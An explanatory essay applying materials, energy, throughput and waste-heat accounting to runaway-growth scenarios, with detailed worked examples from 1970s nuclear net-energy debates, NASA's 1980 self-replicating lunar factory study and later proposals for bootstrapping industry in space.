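# Resource and energy accounting as a test of runaway technology scenarios

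## What does resource accounting measure, and what can it prove?

Resource accounting means adding up the physical inputs an activity needs and comparing the total with what is available. Engineers do it routinely for factories and power grids. It can also test a runaway scenario, a forecast in which a technology's output increases its capacity to grow, so that growth continues or accelerates without much outside help. People have proposed such scenarios for lunar factories that build more factories, molecular machines that copy themselves, and AI systems that improve AI systems. Every round of growth uses materials, energy, machine capacity and time, which an analyst can try to count.

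The usual measure of growth speed is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate g, it equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by g, so a quantity growing at 10 percent a year doubles about every seven years. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million. Most of the work in resource accounting goes into finding what economists call the binding constraint, the input that runs short first and limits how fast the whole system can grow.

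### Four accounts

Nuclear building programmes are a convenient example because people have argued over their resource and energy accounts for fifty years. In *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, Pearce (2008) asked what would happen if reactors supplied all the growth in world energy demand from 2010 to 2050. Nuclear capacity would have to rise from 349 gigawatts (GW) to 18,849 GW, which would take about 18,500 new reactors of 1 GW each.

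The materials account compares the tonnage a programme needs with ore reserves and yearly production. Pearce gives 36,000 tonnes of steel and 480,000 tonnes of concrete for a reactor of roughly this size. The whole programme needs about 670 million tonnes of steel, less than half of what the world's mills now make in a year, so steel is no obstacle. Uranium is harder to judge because miners must dig and crush more rock for each kilogram of fuel as ore gets leaner, and at some grade the extraction takes as much energy as the uranium provides. Scarce materials often limit a programme in this way, by needing more energy to extract.

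The energy account includes that use of energy and all the others. It compares a thing's embodied energy (the energy needed to make it from raw materials) with the energy it later delivers.

Throughput is the output of a machine or an industry per unit of time, often set against its own mass or cost. Pearce's programme needs an average of more than one new reactor a day for forty years, whereas only 434 were running worldwide in 1999. It would also need more forges and construction crews. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, estimated that a modern machine shop or industrial park might take from months to a year to reproduce itself. At that rate, a millionfold expansion would take 2 to 20 years, however cheap energy became. It would also be possible only if the shop could make all its own parts, a property engineers call closure.

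Waste heat is the last item in the accounting because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can shed only by getting slightly warmer. Pearce cites physicist Robert Knox's calculation that human energy use in 2000 warmed the planet by 0.0077 K. Energy use from non-solar sources would have to grow about 130-fold to cause 1 K of warming. The reactor programme would add roughly 0.04 K, including the effect of the two thirds of its heat not converted to electricity.

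### How payback time limits growth

Energy accounting gives the simplest limit on how fast something can grow. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time, the time it needs to produce the energy that went into making it, is 10 days. If all the output of a field of 1,000 such panels is used to make more, its 10,000 MJ a day is enough for 100 new panels, so the field can grow by at most a tenth per day.

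More generally, a fleet with payback time P that grows at rate g spends a share g × P of its output on its own expansion. The share cannot exceed 1. Hence g cannot exceed 1/P, and the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.69 × P. For the panel that comes to 6.9 days. (The answer is less than the ten-day payback because new panels start contributing before the ten days are up.)

This bound is generous. It treats the factories, the land and the labour as free, and it assumes that energy spent this morning becomes a working panel this morning. In practice the energy goes in early, while the panel is still ore or an ingot or a crate on a train. Let d be the delay between spending the energy and switching the panel on. Today's output must then pay for the panels that will start up d days from now, when the fleet, and with it the daily number of additions, will be larger by a factor of exp(g ×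 d). The fastest possible growth rate now solves

g × P × exp(g × d) = 1.

With a payback of 10 days and a delay of 10 days, g is 0.057 per day and the doubling time is 12.2 days, compared with 6.9 days without the delay. If engineers then cut the payback to one day, the doubling time could fall to 0.69 days without a delay, but it falls only to 4.0 days with the ten-day delay. Past a certain point, shortening the supply chain speeds up growth much more than further improving the panel, which has little effect.

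The same arithmetic applies to anything used in its own production, such as the steel in steel mills or the machine tools that make machine tools. Solving for all these feedback loops at once gives the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

### Limits on speed, limits on size

Payback time is a rate limit: it caps how fast a system grows and has no bearing on how large it can become. Ore reserves, land area and tolerable waste heat are size limits. The two interact in a way that is easy to misjudge. A 130-fold increase in energy use sounds remote, and at 2.3 percent growth a year it would take more than two centuries. But it is only seven doublings, so a system that doubled every year would get there in seven years. On the other hand, a size limit slows nothing until the system comes close to it, and a scenario may do all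 its good or harm well below that point. (The 1 K figure is in any case a judgement about how much warming people should accept, which the engineer Albert Rose proposed in 1979. Growth does not physically stop there.)

Each number in an account also rests on an assumption about technology. A limit under present methods is based on the energy and time that today's processes take. An engineering limit is based on what known processes might achieve after long development. The thermodynamic floor is the least energy that the laws of physics allow for a transformation, whatever the technology.

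Uranium enrichment shows how far apart these can be. Pearce gives 2,400 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work for the old gaseous diffusion plants and 40 to 100 for centrifuges. A growth limit calculated from diffusion plants would have been a poor guide to nuclear power as a whole. Other processes have less room for improvement. Slesser's *Energy Analysis* (1978) reports a 1973 study by the chemist Stephen Berry and his student M. Fels, who traced a car from ore to finished vehicle and found that it took about five times the theoretical minimum energy. If the same ratio held for the solar panel, its minimum energy would be 20 MJ and its doubling time could not drop below 1.4 days. That limit applies only to this particular panel, and a design with a fifth of the material would have a lower minimum energy.

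### What a pass or a failure proves

A scenario that needs growth of 5 percent a day passes the panel's energy account, which allows 10 percent. This shows only that energy, counted in this way, does not rule out the scenario, and an uncounted input still might. As Slesser recounts, the economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that energy analysis in general was so obsessed with energy that it hid the scarcity of land, water and copper. Slesser replied, fairly, that energy analysis was meant to supplement economic analysis, not replace it, which concedes that a scenario can pass the energy test and still be limited by something else. A system can grow no faster than its tightest limit allows, so correctly counting another input either lowers the estimated maximum growth rate or leaves it unchanged, and accounts that omit inputs tend to overestimate that rate.

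Failing the accounting test proves more than passing it, but only for the stated technology, as the centrifuge shows, and only if the system must supply its own energy. *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure* (Kessides and Wade, 2010) compares power sources by how long a facility takes to double its capacity using its own surplus energy, after contributing to national demand. The measure includes construction time, load factor, lifetime and the energy a plant uses to run itself. Kessides and Wade also note that energy manufacturers very rarely run their factories only on self-generated power, so a technology with a slow doubling time can grow quickly on outside energy, such as coal. A runaway scenario can rely on this less as it grows, because a system that rivals the rest of the economy in size can no longer depend on outside energy.

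### Dynamic energy analysis in the 1970s

These questions became a public dispute after the 1973 oil shock. Several governments were planning to build reactors quickly, and critics asked whether the programmes would produce any net energy while they were growing so fast.

Conventional analysis covered one power station at a time. Rotty, Perry and Reister (1975), in *Net energy from nuclear power*, analysed nine variants of a 1,000-megawatt station over 30 years, with different reactors, ores and fuel recycling, and found that the electricity far exceeded the energy inputs in every one. John Price thought a single station was the wrong unit of study. His essay "Dynamic energy analysis and nuclear power", published in the Friends of the Earth book *Non-nuclear futures* (Lovins and Price, 1976), takes an approach that follows the whole nuclear programme through time, including unfinished stations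 that use energy but don't yet produce any.

The delay formula shows how much rapid growth can reduce the energy left for society. Suppose stations repay their energy in one year and run for thirty, which is a very good return by the static measure. If the energy to build them is spent, on average, three years before start-up, a programme that doubles every five years uses 21 percent of its output to build more stations, while one that doubles every two years uses 98 percent and leaves almost nothing for society until construction slows. In *Energy payback for energy systems ensembles during growth*, Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) later called the rate at which a fleet generates no new energy its critical growth rate, and also identified an optimum rate at which net energy production is greatest.

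So the reasoning was sound, but the numbers were a problem. In November 1974 the British energy minister Alex Eadie declined to estimate payback times for nuclear stations because, according to Hansard (1974), the record of Parliament, "the methodology is insufficiently advanced". Five months later, according to Hansard (1975), he credited the nuclear programme with a ten-year energy profit of about 85 million tons of coal equivalent. That figure measured the fuel saved by not building fossil-fired stations, which is different from payback. At the end of 1975 the government's Programmes Analysis Unit used a computer model to test a range of building scenarios. Its paper, *Energy analysis of a power generating system* (1975), concluded that any meaningful nuclear investment was unlikely to repay its energy until at least four years after the first station opened. This would be a temporary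 deficit, which is much less serious than a programme never repaying its energy.

Estimates of the energy needed to build one reactor differed more than tenfold. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, collects several in *Energy Analysis of Power Systems* (2014). A 1975 estimate by Peter Chapman, a leading British energy analyst, comes to 13.6 petajoules (PJ) when recalculated for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. A 1977 study by Perry and colleagues put it at 24.1 PJ, and the figure for a somewhat larger Swedish reactor is 2 PJ. Accounting conventions widened the spread, since 24.1 PJ equals about four months of a reactor's output if each unit of electricity counts as the three units of heat a power station would need to generate it, but about eleven months if it counts as one.

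Where to stop counting was just as contentious. In *The Net-Energy Yield of Nuclear Power*, Tyner, Costanza and Fowler (1988) argued that wages, interest and taxes buy goods that took energy to make, so they converted the full money cost of a programme into energy at the economy's average rate. At their mid-range values, a $2 billion reactor embodies about 45 PJ, excluding interest and power lines. They simulated twelve new reactors a year for a century and found net energy that was small at best and negative at worst. This result depends almost entirely on the conversion from money, which counts everything the reactor's builders consume, much of which they would have consumed in any other job. They also compared their best case of 3.27 quads a year (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units) with national consumption of about 70. That comparison is harsher than it looks, because 360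 reactors at their most favourable load factor would produce only about 6.5 quads before any deduction.

The result for Pearce's programme also depends on a single number, the energy payback time. The programme requires growth of 10.5 percent a year, and a payback time of ten years limits growth to 10 percent, so it narrowly fails. But the ten-year figure comes from a 1985 study by Jan Willem Storm van Leeuwen, which gave a range of 1.5 to 92 years for ore of that grade, depending on the region's energy mix. Pearce's definition also counts energy used over the plant's entire life, including decommissioning decades after start-up. The World Nuclear Association puts the payback time at four months, which would raise the limit to 300 percent a year. The association has an obvious interest in the answer, but estimates of the energy used in mining can be checked against reported use. Later work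 by Storm van Leeuwen and a co-author implies that the Rössing uranium mine in Namibia uses 69 PJ a year, while the mine reports using about 1 PJ.

Even if a reactor took eleven months to produce as much energy as was put into it, and that energy had to be supplied three years before the reactor started running, a fleet could double about every two years on its own output. Energy requirements therefore probably never limited the growth of nuclear power. Kessides and Wade recall that American proponents in the 1970s expected nuclear power to replace most coal-fired generation by 2000. It did not, and Tyner and colleagues report that the cost of building reactors soared after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

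## Could a factory on the Moon build copies of itself?

A reactor programme can buy its steel, pumps and concrete from the rest of the economy, but a self-copying factory on the Moon would have no suppliers nearby. An account of its growth therefore has to include every part, chemical and tool needed to build the copy.

In the years after the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for a machine to build a copy of itself. The machine needs a complete description of itself, but it can duplicate that description without interpreting it, so the description doesn't have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) explains the idea with a robot von Neumann imagined, which moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a memory tape. It picks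 up parts one at a time, throws back any that the tape doesn't call for, and joins the others together until it has built a second robot. Then it copies its tape onto the new robot's blank one and switches the robot on. Von Neumann described this robot only informally, and his proof concerns a more abstract machine, a pattern on a checkerboard whose squares each take one of 29 states and react to their four neighbours.

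The parts in the sea are supplied ready-made, though, and are fairly sophisticated. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a row of finished robots that lack only a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which starts up. The first robot has in some sense reproduced, but whoever built the row did nearly all the work. For resource accounting, the case that matters is a factory that starts from soil.

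### A 100-ton seed

NASA became interested in self-copying machinery because it might make enormous projects affordable. In 1979 one of the agency's working groups considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take 100 tons of ordinary machinery 6,000 years, but would take self-copying machinery less than 20. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, then pressed a ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara in 1980 to take up the idea, and four participants formed a team to work on it.

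Their best-known design, the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF), begins as a "seed" of 100 metric tons. It spends a year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres across, then makes 100 tons of its own components a year. Paving robots use mirrors to focus sunlight and melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Mining robots dig soil from a surrounding pit, and a chemical plant dissolves the soil in hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. A fabrication sector casts parts in plaster moulds and trims them with a laser. Assembly robots then put the parts together under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate the mass and power of each subsystem, and the subsystems are grouped here for brevity.

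| Subsystem | Mass (tons) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Solar canopy | 22 | – |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 | – |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

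The 100-ton mass and the one-year replication time are both assumptions. The team chose the mass partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed it, and partly because some equipment stops scaling down at around that seed size. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a ton. The team used one year as a trial value, then estimated what hardware could produce 100 tons in that time. If the hardware weighs between 63 and 146 tons, the seed would copy itself in 0.6 to 1.5 years.

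The factory would need a nominal 1.7 megawatts (MW) of power. Over a full year of operation, it would use about 54 trillion joules, or 540 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of product. The range of 0.47 to 11.5 MW corresponds to roughly 150 to 3,600 MJ per kilogram, and nearly all of the spread comes from the chemical plant. Processes that separate minerals with intense heat use far more energy than those that use acids in water, and the team expected its acid process to fall near the low end.

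The canopy's size allows a rough check of the power estimate. With the Sun overhead, a disc 120 metres across intercepts about 16 MW. Solar cells of 15 percent efficiency, the figure the team used for another design, would turn that into 2.4 MW, or about 1.5 MW averaged over a lunar day if the panels lay flat. The canopy could therefore supply roughly the nominal 1.7 MW. A factory that needed 11.5 MW would have to build several times as much canopy for each copy, so the one-year figure depends heavily on the acid process working as hoped.

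The team's other design came from *Self-replicating systems*, by NASA engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980). Each factory would build complete, separate factories instead of growing outward from a seed. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that each one would need power in the gigawatt range.

### Testing for closure

The team divided closure into three components. Matter closure means the factory can make and assemble all its own parts from local material. Energy closure means it can power the work. Information closure means it can control the work without outside help. The team then tested whether each subsystem could make every item (qualitative closure), make enough of them (quantitative closure), and make them fast enough (throughput closure).

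Information was perhaps the hardest kind of closure to achieve, although it was the easiest to count. The team estimated that fully describing the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card today. But running and repairing an unattended factory takes more than storing its plans. Freitas and Merkle note that the team aimed for 100 percent closure in materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily in information. People on Earth could operate the machines by remote control.

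Making a missing part tends to require other parts that the factory also cannot make. To produce its own ball bearings, for example, a factory needs a bearing machine, which may itself contain parts the factory cannot make. Suppose each kind of part requires, on average, m new kinds. A design that starts with 1,000 kinds then needs 1,000 × (1 + m + m² + ...) in all. The total is 2,000 kinds if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9, but it grows without limit if m is 1 or more.

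Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued that the list of machines needed must end, because existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts, which a finite number of machines can make using a finite number of operations. Earth's industry proves this, since it makes all its own machines. But the set could still be far too big to land on the Moon, and Freitas and Gilbreath concede that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

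### The extraction ratio

The team's most careful work was on chemical elements. Freitas and Zachary (1981) define an extraction ratio, R, as the kilograms of soil a factory must process to obtain one kilogram of finished product. For a single element n,

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the product, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction of it that the plant recovers, which they took to be 93 percent for every element. Hydrogen is a good example. A 100-ton seed needs about 200 kg of it, or 0.2 percent of its mass, while lunar soil contains about 0.005 percent. The ratio is 0.002 / (0.93 × 0.00005), or 43. If the same soil passes through every extraction step in turn, R for the whole factory is simply the largest Rₙ, so the scarcest element in relation to need is the binding constraint.

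They calculated R for three lists of materials. The first came from the LMF design and had 18 elements. The second had 28 and was based on "demandite", the average mix of non-fuel materials that Americans used in 1968. The third had 84, in the proportions used by American industry.

| Materials list | R for full closure | Soil per 100-ton copy (tons) | Time for a chemical plant to process enough soil to replace its own mass |
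|---|---|---|---|
| LMF, 18 elements | 45 | 4,500 | 0.2–0.9 years |
| Demandite, 28 elements | 1,631 | 163,000 | 7–31 years |
| US industry, 84 elements | 2,984 | 298,000 | 13–57 years |

The last column is calculated from plant sizes in the study's appendix on chemistry, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*. Earlier designs for space processing plants needed between 140,000 and 600,000 kg of equipment to process one kilogram of soil per second, so a plant takes 1.6 to 7 days to process its own mass in soil. Multiplying this time by R gives the time needed to obtain the material for a second plant. If the chemical plant makes up a fifth of the factory, copying the whole factory takes five times as long, or roughly 65 to 285 years for 84 elements.

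This is why a factory that had to extract every element industry uses would take so long to copy itself. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* puts the replication time for 84 elements at 100 to 1,000 years. An earlier design by Freitas, which would have extracted them from asteroid material, had an R of 26,800 and needed 500 years to replicate. A bigger chemical plant does not solve the problem, because the factory has to copy the plant too.

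Most of the factory's mass is much easier to obtain. Lunar soil is about 41 percent oxygen, 20 percent silicon, 13 percent iron and 7 percent aluminium, and Freitas and Zachary found that all three lists pass 90 percent closure at an R of only 2 to 14. The last tenth can require a hundred or more times as much digging as the rest. They concluded that a factory should either import 5 to 10 percent of its mass as "vitamin parts" or have a design that closely matches the soil's composition. The tonnage of imported parts would grow as fast as the factory.

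The 18-element design takes the second approach. It uses aluminium wire with spun basalt for insulation, so it needs no copper or plastic. Its lasers run on carbon dioxide because solid-state lasers use elements such as neodymium and yttrium, which are rare on the Moon. It makes nitric acid by passing nitrogen and oxygen through an electric arc, with a yield of 2.5 percent at best, because the usual method needs platinum. Substitutions like this one reduce the digging but use more energy.

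Even then, there is barely enough hydrogen. At the R of 40 that the appendix uses, the soil mined in a year contains 200 kg of it, and the planned stocks of water, ammonia and acids use all but 5 percent, leaving 10 kg to cover losses. The casting system alone needs 483 kg of water, which it recycles once a day along with its plaster. If it lost a thousandth of that water in each cycle, the year's losses would contain about 20 kg of hydrogen, twice the allowance. The appendix suggests mining soils richer in hydrogen, digging more, accepting slower replication, or importing a little hydrogen from Earth. None of these looks fatal to the scheme, but the claim of full closure depends on recycling water with very little loss.

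The team had much less evidence about parts. The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* says a rigorous demonstration would need a list of every screw and spring in the seed and would take tens of thousands of hours of work, while the entire summer study took about 10,000. The team argued instead that four processes (plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make the kinds of part found in most machines. It also checked whether parts could be made fast enough. If each part weighs 0.1 kg, the seed has about a million parts. A casting robot that makes 100 at a time must complete 10,000 cycles a year, or one every 52 minutes, which leaves about 30 seconds to shape the mould for each part. That rate seems achievable for brackets and gears, but the calculation leaves out electronics.

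### How fast the factory would multiply

After the set-up year, each seed builds one copy a year, so there are 2^(T − 1) seeds in year T. In year 10, the 512 seeds together produce 51,200 tons a year.

Growth is faster if the seeds share the work. Two seeds can build the next one in half a year and three can build it in a third of a year, so the time in years for N seeds is T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. By year 10 this gives 12,367 seeds and about 1.2 million tons a year, 24 times as much as simple doubling. The doubling time approaches 0.69 years, which is also the limit from the payback formula when payback takes one year and new equipment starts work immediately. That is optimistic, since a three-month delay between spending effort on a machine and switching it on would lengthen the doubling time to 0.85 years.

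Freitas and Gilbreath's NASA volume and the web draft of Freitas and Zachary's paper both give the annual output of N seeds as 100 × log₂N tons. This formula cannot be right, because 512 seeds would produce only 900 tons. The correct output is 100 tons per seed, which is the figure used in the NASA volume's table.

The years in these sums are working years. The same table counts two calendar years for each, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and any given place on the Moon is dark half the time. *LMF Paving Robot Subsystem* allows the robots 31.4 million seconds to lay the floor, about as many as in a calendar year, although they start work again at each lunar dawn. The million tons a year that the NASA volume forecasts in "just 10 years" would therefore take about 20 calendar years to reach.

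The Moon's area hardly limits growth on this timescale. After 18 working years the shared-work case reaches 3.7 billion tons a year, close to the team's estimate for all of human industry at the time, from seeds covering about 1 percent of the Moon. Covering the rest would take only four or five more working years. Geometry could slow growth earlier. Two other participants in the summer study, Vidya Taneja and Peter Walsh, pointed out that a factory surrounded by its own copies has nowhere to put new ones, after which growth becomes quadratic instead of exponential. The team replied that transport corridors could keep the interior supplied. That is reasonable, but longer journeys need more vehicles, which the growth formulas omit.

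### The seven-ton chip plant

Electronics is the weakest entry in the account. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives the seed's chip-making plant a mass of 7 tons and a power draw of 20 kilowatts, citing only a personal communication. The summary table in the main chapter lists 3 tons for electronics. Neither figure can be part of the 63-ton minimum for the seed, because that total includes only 137 kg for the whole fabrication sector.

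One extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, weighs well over 100 tons and draws about a megawatt. It would outweigh the entire seed and use more than half of the seed's nominal power. A leading-edge chip factory has several of these machines among hundreds of other tools and can draw 100 MW or more, about 5,000 times the power allotted to the lunar plant.

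The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the seed could manage with much cruder chips, though it would need many of them. The team estimated that the seed's computers need about 16 billion bits of working memory. Memory chips in 1980 held about 64,000 bits, so each copy of the factory would need around 240,000 of them, or about one every two minutes for a year. A single modern memory chip can hold all 16 billion bits, but making one takes a modern factory. With either kind of chip, the lunar plant would also have to reproduce its own lenses, vacuum pumps and ultra-pure chemicals, and the team did not show that it could.

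A heavy chip plant would not necessarily make growth slow, but it would raise the minimum size at which full closure is possible. If the smallest workable plant weighed 7,000 tons, a 100-ton seed would need about 70 years to make it, which is far too long. The same plant would be only 7 percent of the mass of a 100,000-ton industrial complex. A factory below the minimum size would have to import its chips, at least at first. These early shipments would be small, because the central computer is only about 2 percent of the seed's mass.

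### What the team recommended

Freitas and Gilbreath present the seed mainly as a proof of principle and describe the subsystem figures as crude estimates. They say that feasibility "has been at least tentatively demonstrated" and that partial closure might make more economic sense in the near term.

The study's *Conclusions and Recommendations* nevertheless urged NASA to start at once on a small laboratory demonstration and to aim for a working lunar factory early in the twenty-first century. The demonstration would begin with ready-made parts, as in von Neumann's model, and progress to raw materials. First a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied components, and the copy would have to assemble another. Later versions would start from metal bars and sheets, making their own parts and the machines that make the parts, and the final version would start from ore and soil. Von Tiesenhausen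 and Darbro laid out a 20-year development programme.

Frosch left NASA when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle report that the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. Von Tiesenhausen proposed a further study of how to achieve closure, apparently without result. The leading roboticist Charles Rosen, who admired the work, failed to get National Science Foundation money for self-replicating robots. By 1983 Frosch knew of nobody working seriously on the subject. Twenty-three years after the summer study, the Foresight Institute article *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* lamented that no useful self-replicating system yet existed. This history is weak evidence that such a factory is impossible, because NASA never paid for even the laboratory stage.

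## How much would have to be shipped from Earth to start an industry in space?

A factory that imports a few percent of its parts is much easier to design than one that imports nothing, but shipping those parts from Earth costs money. In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill argued that the imports could be small enough for a space industry to pay for itself.

### O'Neill's colonies and power satellites

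In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) proposed rotating cylinders in which thousands of people would live and work. He thought the first could house 10,000 people by 1988. From about 2014, each colony's workforce would build another colony every six years, so this was a runaway scenario with a six-year doubling time.

The first colony would weigh half a million tons, about as much as a supertanker. In his testimony to Congress, *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth* (1975), O'Neill explained that moving a ton into free space from the Moon takes a twentieth of the energy needed from Earth. A "mass driver", an electric launcher several miles long, would fling lunar soil to a collector in space. He calculated that it could launch 300 to 1,000 times its own mass in six years, so a launcher of 500 to 1,700 tons could supply the material for the whole colony.

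According to PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976), a consultants' review, the Moon would provide 98 percent of the construction material. The other 2 percent comes to 10,000 tons. PRC quotes a cost of $100 billion for the first colony, give or take $50 billion. The colony's owners would recover this by selling electricity from solar power satellites, which, according to *Electricity from Space* (2016), the engineer Peter Glaser proposed in 1968. They would collect sunlight in high orbit, where it is almost never dark, and beam the energy to the ground as microwaves.

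The plan depended on launch costs. O'Neill's 1977 book assumed $10 million per Space Shuttle flight, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. By 1981 the subsidised price was $38 million, and a 1985 accounting put the full cost as high as $180 million, or roughly $100 million in 1977 money. At the Shuttle's design payload of 29.5 tons, that raises the cost per kilogram from about $340 to $3,400.

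Compare that with what a satellite could earn. At the initial price in PRC, 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 10-gigawatt satellite running all the time brings in $1.3 billion a year. The standard design weighed about 98,000 tons. Launching all of it from Earth would use up 25 years of revenue at $340 per kilogram and 250 years at $3,400. If only a tenth of the mass came from Earth, the launch bill would be about 2.5 years of revenue at the lower cost and 25 years at the higher. The tenfold rise in launch costs therefore cancelled the whole saving from using the Moon. (O'Neill wanted a cheaper freight rocket based on the Shuttle's engines, but NASA never built it.)

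Two official reviews in 1981 dealt mainly with satellites launched from Earth. A National Research Council committee advised against funding their development in the following decade. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that too little was known about the technology, costs and environmental effects to decide either way. Energy prices then fell and research funding ran out. Senator William Proxmire had already promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy" of space colonies. The Space Studies Institute, which O'Neill had founded, continued to pursue the lunar version on a much smaller scale, issuing a request for proposals titled *SPS Built of Lunar Materials* in 1984.

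### What the 1979 contractors found

NASA also paid for two studies of how much of a power satellite could be made from lunar material. General Dynamics' *Lunar Resources Utilization for Space Construction* (1979) started from the standard 97,550-ton satellite. Fifteen uses of materials made up 90 percent of its mass, and the company proposed a lunar substitute for each. Some substitutions were easy, such as aluminium wire for copper. The hardest was foamed glass for graphite composite, which required 3.67 times the mass and a kind of foamed glass that had yet to be invented. The redesigned satellite would weigh 112,220 tons, of which 10,300 would come from Earth.

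General Dynamics estimated a 57 to 65 percent chance that savings on transport alone would make the lunar route cheaper by the 30th satellite. The chance rose to 89 to 93 percent when the company also counted the efficiency of a single, purpose-built factory in space. The second estimate is less convincing, because a builder on Earth could set up a purpose-built factory too.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, managed by Smith, designed the factory. In *Off Planet Industry*, Smith (1980) writes that it would take in about 143,000 tons of lunar material a year and 4,900 tons from Earth, or 3.3 percent of the total. Of the imports, 3,500 tons would be parts for klystrons, the tubes that generate the microwaves. Another 3,400 tons of components from Earth would be added at final assembly, reducing the lunar share of the finished satellite to roughly 90 percent. The team left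 out the lunar base and all transport, and Smith acknowledges that nobody had established whether the whole system would be profitable.

Freitas and Gilbreath cite these studies, along with one by O'Neill's group, as evidence that 90 to 96 percent closure is attainable in "nonreplicating" production. The MIT plant made satellites, but its own 60 or so types of machine came from Earth. A plant that copied itself would have to make those machines too, so those percentages are closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of what a first self-copying plant could achieve.

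### The bill for the last few percent

Suppose a 100-ton plant did reach 96 percent closure. After ten doublings it would weigh 102,400 tons. It would have added 102,300 tons and imported 4 percent of that, or about 4,100 tons, half of it during the last doubling. In general, a plant of starting mass M with closure c imports

(1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1)

over n doublings.

| Closure | Imports over 10 doublings (tons) | Imports over 20 doublings (tons) |
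|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,200 | 10.5 million |
| 96% | 4,100 | 4.2 million |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1.0 million |
| 99.9% | 100 | 105,000 |

At 96 percent closure, each imported ton supports 25 tons of new plant, which is excellent for a project of fixed size but not enough for a runaway scenario. If rockets can land 1,000 tons a year, the plant can add at most 25,000 tons a year, however fast its machines work, so exponential growth becomes linear. To keep the yearly shipment constant while the plant grew exponentially, engineers would have to halve the imported share each time the plant doubled.

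Energy is much less of a problem. Freitas and Gilbreath put the energy payback time of solar power plants in space at around ten days, because mirrors there can be very light. They also calculated that the energy needed to put a kilogram into orbit would cost about 50 cents if bought as electricity, while they expected the price of a Shuttle launch to be about $1,000 per kilogram.

### Starting with machines that cannot copy themselves

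In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) proposed landing equipment too limited to copy itself and having each generation of machines build a more capable one. The aim was to avoid both a heavy initial shipment and ever-growing imports from Earth.

The first set weighs 7.7 tons. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. People on Earth operate the robots. The set turns 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 4 kilograms of parts, but the metals it makes are poor, so the second generation is 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare it to the machinery of the 1700s. Later generations add plastics, better alloys and more capable robots, and replace the crude machines.

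Electronics are about 5 percent of the mass of the first set, and they are shipped from Earth for longer than any other part. Shipments consist of complete machines at first, then boxes of electronics, then only chips. The share of electronics made on the Moon is 90 percent in the third generation, 95 in the fourth, 99 in the fifth and 100 in the sixth.

The team ran the model at two speeds. With the printers working at their full rate, 41 tons landed on the Moon grow into as much as 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half that rate, 12 tons landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. The slower industry stays near 100 tons until it can make its own chips, so it imports few of them. At the full rate, electronics making up 5 percent of 40,000 tons would weigh 2,000 tons, so the tonnage imported depends heavily on when lunar chip-making starts.

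Several other assumptions change the outcome.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Sunlight available 40% of the time instead of 70% | Growth falls by more than a factor of ten |
| Printers run at the commercial speeds of the time, 0.10–0.15 kg an hour | Each generation takes up to 10 years instead of 2 |
| Robots assemble machines three times faster | About 12 tons landed, even at the full rate |
| Robots assemble machines three times slower | About 83 tons landed, or 6 to 8 more years |

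Printer speed is probably the most important assumption, since the baseline uses 0.5 kilograms an hour, several times what printers could then do. The minimum time a printer needs to make its own mass is that mass divided by its output rate. Metzger and colleagues give about three months for a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70 percent of the time. The figure should be nearly six months; three is right for their smaller, 169-kilogram model. They reasonably suggest printing moulds and casting the parts instead, which should be much quicker.

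Chip-making is a harder problem. The model does not show that a lunar industry could reach 100 percent closure in electronics, because the team entered the percentages for each generation as targets. The slower scenario ends with 156 tons of equipment, including everything needed to make chips, but a single leading-edge lithography machine on Earth weighs most of that amount. The team planned to start with cruder chips, but nobody has listed and weighed the equipment for a complete lunar chip plant. On the other hand, ice at the lunar poles, which the 1980 NASA team did not know about, would largely solve the hydrogen shortage that constrained its 100-ton seed.

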